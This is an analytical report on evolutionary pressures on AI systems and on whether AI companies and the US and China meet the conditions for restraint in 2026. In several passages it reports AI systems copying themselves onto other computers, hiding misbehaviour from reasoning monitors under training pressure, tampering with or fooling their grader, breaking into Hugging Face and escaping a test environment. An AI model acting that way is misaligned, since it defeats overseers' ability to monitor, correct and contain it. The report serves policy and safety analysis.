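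The mechanisms that sustain cooperation among people might not make AIs cooperate with us. Reciprocity depends on what each partner can offer, and a slow, expensive human may have little to offer a far more capable machine. Selection for helping relatives could lead AIs to favour others that share their code, and AI-only groups might outcompete groups that include people. On Hendrycks's account, these mechanisms could make AIs cooperate with each other in ways that harm us.

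His argument is more conditional than his title. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and proposes several ways to oppose it. Developers could design better motivations for AI agents and inspect how the agents work internally. Companies could give each agent a limited goal within a larger organisation, as they do with departments. Governments could regulate, and a coalition of cooperative AIs, which he calls an "AI Leviathan", could restrain selfish ones. The example of the two agents assumes that owners want an agent that breaks the law discreetly. If the owner pays the fine or goes to prison when the agent fails, the extra options are worth much less.

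### Domesticated or feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that the development of AI looks more like the domestication of animals than like evolution in the wild. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. An article in Human Progress explains that breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, so most dogs are friendly, whereas house cats are only partly domesticated because most roam freely. AI developers likewise decide which models to copy, change or discard. In the talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry maintained that even a highly competitive race would be unlikely to make AIs selfish or hungry for power.

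However, breeders do not always want gentle animals. People have bred some dogs to fight other animals, and a company or an army under pressure may want an AI that is ruthless towards its rivals. The comparison with domestication is therefore a good answer to the claim that AIs will evolve purposes of their own, but it does little to answer the claim that competition will make their owners careless. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

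*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two settings in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, humans define success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems survive and spread by themselves in an open environment, which determines what is selected. AI could evolve much faster in an ecosystem than living things do, because a system could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design instead of waiting for helpful mutations to occur by chance. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the researchers suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive and then find the code for them, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

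Their main recommendation is that humans should keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works. In a commentary published in July, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said they had "overstated" how near it was.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that the danger is too great to wait for certainty. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. They admitted that this is not yet evolution, but said it removes one of the obstacles. They also argued that breeding can go wrong. Developers cannot follow how an AI works, so they increasingly judge it by what it does and may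 miss rare catastrophic failures.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less comforting for a system that runs on a huge scale. After 10,000 harmless test runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that failures are rarer than about 3 in 10,000, so a system that runs a million times might still fail about 300 times. A single failure of a powerful AI could also be a disaster, far worse than a dog bite.

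Boudry also objected to talk of AI deception. A moth whose wings mislead predators leaves more offspring, so the deception helps spread its genes. A language model in use gains no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. That seems right for a single conversation, but developers can accidentally select for concealment during training, even if the system has no interests. When developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

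The two sides disagree less about what to do. Boudry thinks demands for precaution often ignore the benefits people lose, as when fears about genetically modified crops kept vitamin-enriched rice from malnourished children. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. If some got loose anyway, he would use domesticated AIs to hunt them down, and he notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would survive without humans, unlike a parasite that killed all its hosts.

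A regulator would also need to know when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable limits and a formal assessment of how far a system, including the software around the model, can evolve.

### Helping humans as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) provides a mathematical model of when selection would favour AIs that help people, which neither side in that exchange had offered. The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of an AI model. Instances that share an AI model and its infrastructure form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from a few months to a year.

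In Lo and Zhao's terms, a self-directed AI instance spends everything it earns on making more copies of itself, while an aligned one gives up a share c of its earnings to provide a service to humans. Helping makes humanity richer and better able to support AI, but that benefits every lineage, including those that don't help. If humans treat all AIs alike, a lineage that helps therefore grows more slowly than those that don't.

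Helping people can benefit an AI lineage because its instances may all fail together. A flaw in a shared model, a power failure or an order to shut down could stop thousands of copies at once, and many would need people to restart them. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times, but it saves the lineage after such a failure if people prefer to restart the AIs that helped them.

Suppose a shared failure happens in 5% of generations. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.35. After a failure, people restart every helpful instance and no others. A lineage that never helps leaves the most copies on average, 1.425 per generation, but the first failure wipes it out. In the long run, a lineage that always helps grows by about 33% per generation, and one that helps half the time grows by about 35%. Selection favours the lineage that helps half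 the time because growth compounds, so one very bad generation can erase the growth of many earlier ones.

In practice people will make mistakes about which AIs helped, and AIs may be able to recover without them. Let p be the chance of a shared failure, and let s be the accuracy of human help, so that people restart helpful instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. Let a be the AIs' own ability to recover, as a fraction of what human help provides. If people offer no reward apart from restarting failed systems, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

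p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

Selection favours never helping if this value is negative and always helping if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second term grows when people restart the wrong AIs or AIs can restart themselves. The table gives the result for p = 5% and c = 10%.

| Accuracy of human help (s) | AIs cannot recover alone (a = 0) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 |
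|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours helpful behaviour only if people are accurate enough and AIs remain dependent enough on them. In this example, people must be more than 74% accurate even if AIs cannot recover at all without them. With perfect accuracy, selection stops favouring help once AIs can recover about 53% as well alone as with human help. Both conditions are stricter when shared failures are rare. If p is 2%, the required accuracy rises to 86%, and help disappears once a reaches about 0.2.

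Rewards in normal times would be much more effective. If an AI that people favour earns an extra fraction B of its normal earnings, selection favours constant help whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 10% (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough, even for AIs that could recover from any failure on their own. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. The condition makes precise the idea of changing what competition rewards, but such rewards work only while humans control something that AIs need in order to multiply.

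### How the advantage disappears

Selection can remove the dependence on people that made helping them worthwhile. A lineage might spend part of its earnings on its own means of recovery instead of on people. In Lo and Zhao's model, doing both is never optimal unless they give the same recovery per unit spent. With 95% accuracy, and p and c as before, helping brings a lineage nine units of recovery for every unit it spends. The lineage helps people about 45% of the time while its own technology offers fewer than nine units, and stops helping once the technology offers more.

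AIs can outgrow their dependence on human help by multiplying, even if their technology never improves. Suppose there are a million instances, people have a fixed total capacity to restart them, and each instance's own ability to recover is a tenth of its share of human help. With perfect accuracy, selection favours helping about 40% of the time. At four million instances, each one's share of human help is a quarter as large and the figure falls to 12%, and above about 5.3 million it is zero. Helpful behaviour is then lost permanently if AIs can keep multiplying without human help. If they cannot, shared failures keep reducing their numbers, and it can return.

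Human accuracy may decay too. Checking what AIs do takes effort, while people who never check enjoy most of the benefits. If the benefits are entirely shared, those who check do worse and become rarer, until AIs have no reason to help anyone. If people who check keep part of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it from the start. Much the same problem arose in an earlier model when users stopped checking safe products. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, which seems much too slow to matter. A government could use taxes to pay inspectors long before such a trait spread or disappeared.

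### When some alignment is not enough

An AI population that helps people some of the time may still harm them overall. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as the number of AIs per person rises. If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of help does good, AIs must help about half the time for humanity to survive a very large AI population. If it does three times as much harm, they must help about three quarters of the time. But without rewards, selection never favours helping more than a fraction p/c of the time. That limit is 50% in the example, and at 90% accuracy selection favours helping only 38% of the time.

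Humans could then decline even while AIs helped them more than a third of the time. A smaller human population could also restart fewer AIs, which would weaken the AIs' incentive to help and could speed up the decline. If AIs could not recover without people, their population would shrink too, which would eventually stop the human decline. Under the model's assumptions, AIs that depend entirely on humans therefore cannot drive them to extinction.

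These results depend on invented numbers and on the assumption that self-directed AI is harmful, but much commercial software earns money for its owner without harming anyone. The model also leaves out the owners, who may restart a profitable system whether or not it has helped the public. The model is useful because it shows that dependence on humans and mutual benefit are not enough to make selection favour AIs that help.

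Lo and Zhao find that if inspectors make mistakes, penalties must be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour but not so strong that hiding it becomes the better strategy. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the model, once people lift restrictions on which systems may spread, helpful behaviour gradually erodes unless they keep rewarding it.

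## Whether the conditions for restraint hold among AI companies and governments

OpenAI stopped training models for a time after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a leading company can stop briefly while its rivals carry on. Slowing down for months or years is harder. Rivals are likely to do it only if they all fear disaster enough to give up a chance of winning, and it helps if they are few and not too evenly matched. They also need to deal with each other repeatedly, see what the others are doing, have some way to respond to cheating, and be legally free to agree.

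### What the companies said

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pausing on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. On 4 June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) summarises its conditions as agreement from its peers around the world and some means of enforcement. Dropping the earlier commitment supports the claim that a company won't hold back alone for long, but it isn't evidence that companies would refuse to hold back together.

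On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The signers wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask their employers to slow down now. They also wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone.

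Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in the first of his two pacing essays that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed that day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the whole sequence took nine hours.

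Endorsing a slower pace requires little of a company. One that meant to race could do it too, and would gain if its rivals took the idea seriously. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and a leader has the least to lose from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Altman's support is somewhat better evidence of willingness to slow down, since OpenAI was behind Anthropic.

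### What the companies did

OpenAI paused training again in September. Fortune reported on the 26th that the company's agents had escaped a secure test environment for a second time. Both pauses followed OpenAI's own accidents, so they show that it will interrupt its work in response to one, but not that it has adopted a slower pace. By mid-November OpenAI had also brought in outside evaluators, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded".

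Amodei published his second essay in November, with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out five principles:

- companies assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test and audit them
- evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees
- a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors without human help
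- the industry paces the frontier

Most of these measures would make it easier to see what a company is doing. Only the speed limit and the pacing itself would directly slow anyone down.

Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released two new models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared a lull in August to the yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and nobody overtakes, but he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. The lull lasted a few weeks and may not have been restraint.

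The best measurement of speed comes from METR, which used internal data from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence. There is no public sign that any of the companies has slowed its overall progress, but October was too soon for a slowdown announced in September to have had much effect, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone without it.

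On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also some who want faster AI development. The signatures show that many informed people have little trust in the company's promises, but they don't add to the evidence about its conduct.

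### Fear, prizes and close rivals

The heads of the four companies now talk as if they share a fear of losing control, but the US president does not. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Donald Trump blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that after meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main safeguard.

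*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is the clearest recent warning from the Chinese side. It said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A joint pause holds only if the less worried side would keep it, and Americans usually assume that side is China. One essay doesn't establish Chinese policy, but this one suggests that the less worried side could as easily be the United States.

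The commercial prize is enormous. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June and went public in November at $1.3 trillion. Karpf notes that the company expected to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside AI companies. It would also hurt an AI company directly. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups that buy AI from Anthropic and OpenAI became uneasy after the September pledges.

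Nobody knows how much military advantage winning the race would bring. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. If a lead lasts only a few months, winning is worth less and restraint is easier.

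There are few leading companies, which makes restraint easier, but they are nearly level, which increases the incentive to race. GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of capability and trails it by three points on another. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state gains most from racing when it is level with its rival, and the same reasoning applies to companies. Company leaders often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, but Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks the strongest pressure on these companies has come from each other. If she is right, an agreement among American companies could remove much of the pressure without waiting for China to agree, though they would still face competition from Chinese developers who kept going.

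### How long the game lasts and who can see it

The same companies compete at every release, so each can respond to a rival's recklessness in the next round. They lose that ability if one of them reaches recursive self-improvement and gains a permanent lead. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect this as soon as next summer. In the earlier example, where breaking away was worth as much as five rounds of joint restraint, companies that expected only three more rounds would break away. Belief in an imminent breakthrough can therefore remove the incentive to cooperate even if the breakthrough never comes.

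Companies can see each other's products but not their unreleased models. METR had unusual access, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR also judged that the company's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. So self-reporting isn't enough, and rivals can't read the evidence themselves. Embedded evaluators could address this by publishing only whether the company had kept to an agreed limit, though in Fudenberg and Koh's model quicker detection prevents pacing from breaking down only at intermediate levels of danger.

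If an evaluator found a breach, the other companies could do little except speed up again, because no regulator is yet responsible for enforcing a common pace. Hashim and colleagues describe two sets of proposals from November. The California proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set a national minimum standard and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Because these are still proposals, they do little to deter a company from cheating today.

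### Whether companies may agree

Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to compete less. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying users nationwide. They argue that the four public endorsements of 12 September amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

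The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, since four executives can say similar things on the same day without having made one. A precise agreement with penalties would bind the companies, but it would also give the plaintiffs a much stronger case than vague public support, which is relatively safe in law and binds nobody.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. Regulation would be simpler, because a speed limit set by law would require no private agreement. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The courts have not yet decided whether the companies may set a limit themselves.

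### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit that followed. Both describe a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the White House added that the next exchange would be by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's account includes the principle that AI must stay under human control.

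The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit them to the most dangerous future systems. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" in the same places.

The agreement does not limit development and has no means of enforcement or verification. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, reported "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, and not as arms control. That seems right, because a channel for incidents does not change each side's payoff from racing. The channel could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI for an enemy attack, and regular contact might slowly make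 each side more confident about the other.

American policy on chips has moved in the other direction. Since 19 November, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely.

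The two governments also disagree over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

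If the American official is right, the usual argument against slowing down, that China would keep going at the same speed, gets weaker. A follower that learns from the leader's models has less to learn from when the leader slows. But the accusation also makes restraint harder politically, because it gives Americans another reason to expect bad faith. Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes what he calls a technological security dilemma, in which American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant and Washington then takes that self-reliance as a reason for more restrictions.

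### Is restraint rational for the two states?

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the worked two-player game, restraint is rational for a government only if the risk of losing control is high enough (above 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good) and the government is confident enough that the other will also hold back.

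Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained, but she doesn't think this requires trust. She proposes shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. Unlike an immediate pause, such an agreement doesn't require the two governments to agree on the danger today. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 15% and China at 5%, so China would break a pause. If an agreed sign of trouble would raise those figures to 25% and 15%, both could promise now to stop when it appeared. The sign would have to come before the disaster, and both governments would have to see it.

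The leader and the follower also have different interests in a pause. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to drop that threat in exchange for a mutual deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and both firms hold the slower pace only after that. It is hard to imagine an American president offering China those terms. The threat could also confirm what some in China already suspect. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment.

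Others have given up on slowing the race and hope to make it less dangerous. In their article published by the University of Technology Sydney, Zhang and Du point out that a cyber incident caused by AI could spread through software and supply chains that the United States and China both use, so each gains from helping to contain it. They also describe a smaller dilemma that companies face within the race. A company that reports a failure makes everyone safer, but the publicity hurts the company and the report may show attackers where to strike. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss.

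So far the two governments have done roughly what these writers recommend. This is the easiest kind of cooperation, and it is worth having. But sharing news of incidents helps mainly with accidents from which people can recover, and they might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race exposes a country to a "triple risk": its rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, or both countries may lose control of what they build. Advocates of racing concentrate on the first risk. They seldom mention that racing does not guarantee victory, so a country that provokes an all-out contest may only help its rival win sooner.

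An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a state that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead. A hidden cyberattack may also have weakened one of them before the fighting starts. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the United States and China already have a dangerous dispute.

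They are more doubtful that either side would attack the other's data centres to stop a superintelligence project, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a government into doing so again. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but they are also more likely to be careless about controlling it.

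The third risk, that an AI escapes human control, changes the comparison most because both sides would lose, whereas in an ordinary arms race one side's loss is usually the other's gain. In a large 2023 survey, 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should improve safety by itself where it can, cooperate where it can't, and avoid provoking China into a race it may not yet have joined. Their argument is persuasive about the danger of racing, but less so about whether a government can escape the race alone, since one side's restraint reduces the risk of war and accident only if the other doesn't build what the first holds back from building.

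### How inspectors could verify a slowdown

Governments cannot detect algorithms by satellite, so most proposals for verification rely on the large numbers of specialised chips that frontier models need. Yonadav Shavit set out the best-known scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in large data centres would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. The owner would keep records showing which training run had produced each snapshot, and inspectors would check the snapshots against the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

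Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a country had a million registered chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. A small sample would be enough because a large run leaves traces on many chips. But the calculation does not apply to chips that were never registered, so most of the difficulty lies in the supply chain.

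Other proposals use satellite images and electricity consumption to find data centres, and whistleblowers or inspections to check what happens inside them. All of these work best if dangerous development needs a lot of hardware. Better algorithms reduce that need, and distillation may let a developer copy an advance with less hardware. A limit that inspectors could verify today might therefore have to become stricter every year. The September summit produced no such measures, and the risk of inspectors learning secrets is at least as serious with AI as it was with missiles.

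### Whether competition has made AI less safe

A race could be hard to stop and still do little harm to safety. Evidence of how much racing harms safety comes mostly from companies' policies and decisions, because there is no way to observe how the past few years would have gone with only one developer.

Several companies have tied their safety rules to what competitors do. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months previously. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitments the following year. Anthropic also said it withheld the evidence redacted from METR's report, which bears on public safety, because publishing it would give other developers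 an advantage.

There is also some evidence of restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Two months later it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. A company with a lead like that can wait without falling behind. The case therefore supports the view that competitors can be careful, but also that being careful is harder when competition is close.

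OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and stopped training, even though, as Zhang and Du observe, that kind of honesty hurts a company. The law also gives companies a reason to be careful. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". Large companies may even profit from strict rules, because they already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. Critics quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) fear that regulation will entrench these companies against start-ups. This motive is selfish, but it might still promote safety, as long as the rules also cover the largest companies.

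Competition has clearly weakened companies' promises to stop and made them more secretive. It has probably shortened some testing. It is much harder to tell whether it has made the released models more dangerous, because safety methods and capabilities have both improved and competition drives spending on both.

### The conditions in December 2026

The table treats a condition as met only if it holds in practice. A proposal or a public promise counts as partial at most.

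| Condition | Leading American companies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fear of disaster | Partly met: four chief executives support a slower pace, with no common estimate of the risk | Partly met: both governments discuss the danger, but Trump calls the concerns exaggerated |
| Limited advantage for the winner | Unmet: investors expect vast profits from leading | Unknown: a lead might be decisive or soon vanish |
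| Few rivals, not too close | Partly met: few companies, but nearly level | Partly met: two main rivals, with the gap in dispute |
| Repeated dealings | Partly met: frequent releases, unless one company pulls away for good | Partly met: a new dialogue with little history |
| Visible progress | Partly met: some outside evaluators, with evidence withheld | Unmet: no inspections or agreed monitoring |
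| Credible response to cheating | Unmet: no penalty except a renewed race | Partly met: chip controls give Washington some leverage, but no agreement links them to restraint |
| Legal room to agree | Unknown: the antitrust suit is undecided | Met: the two governments are free to negotiate limits |
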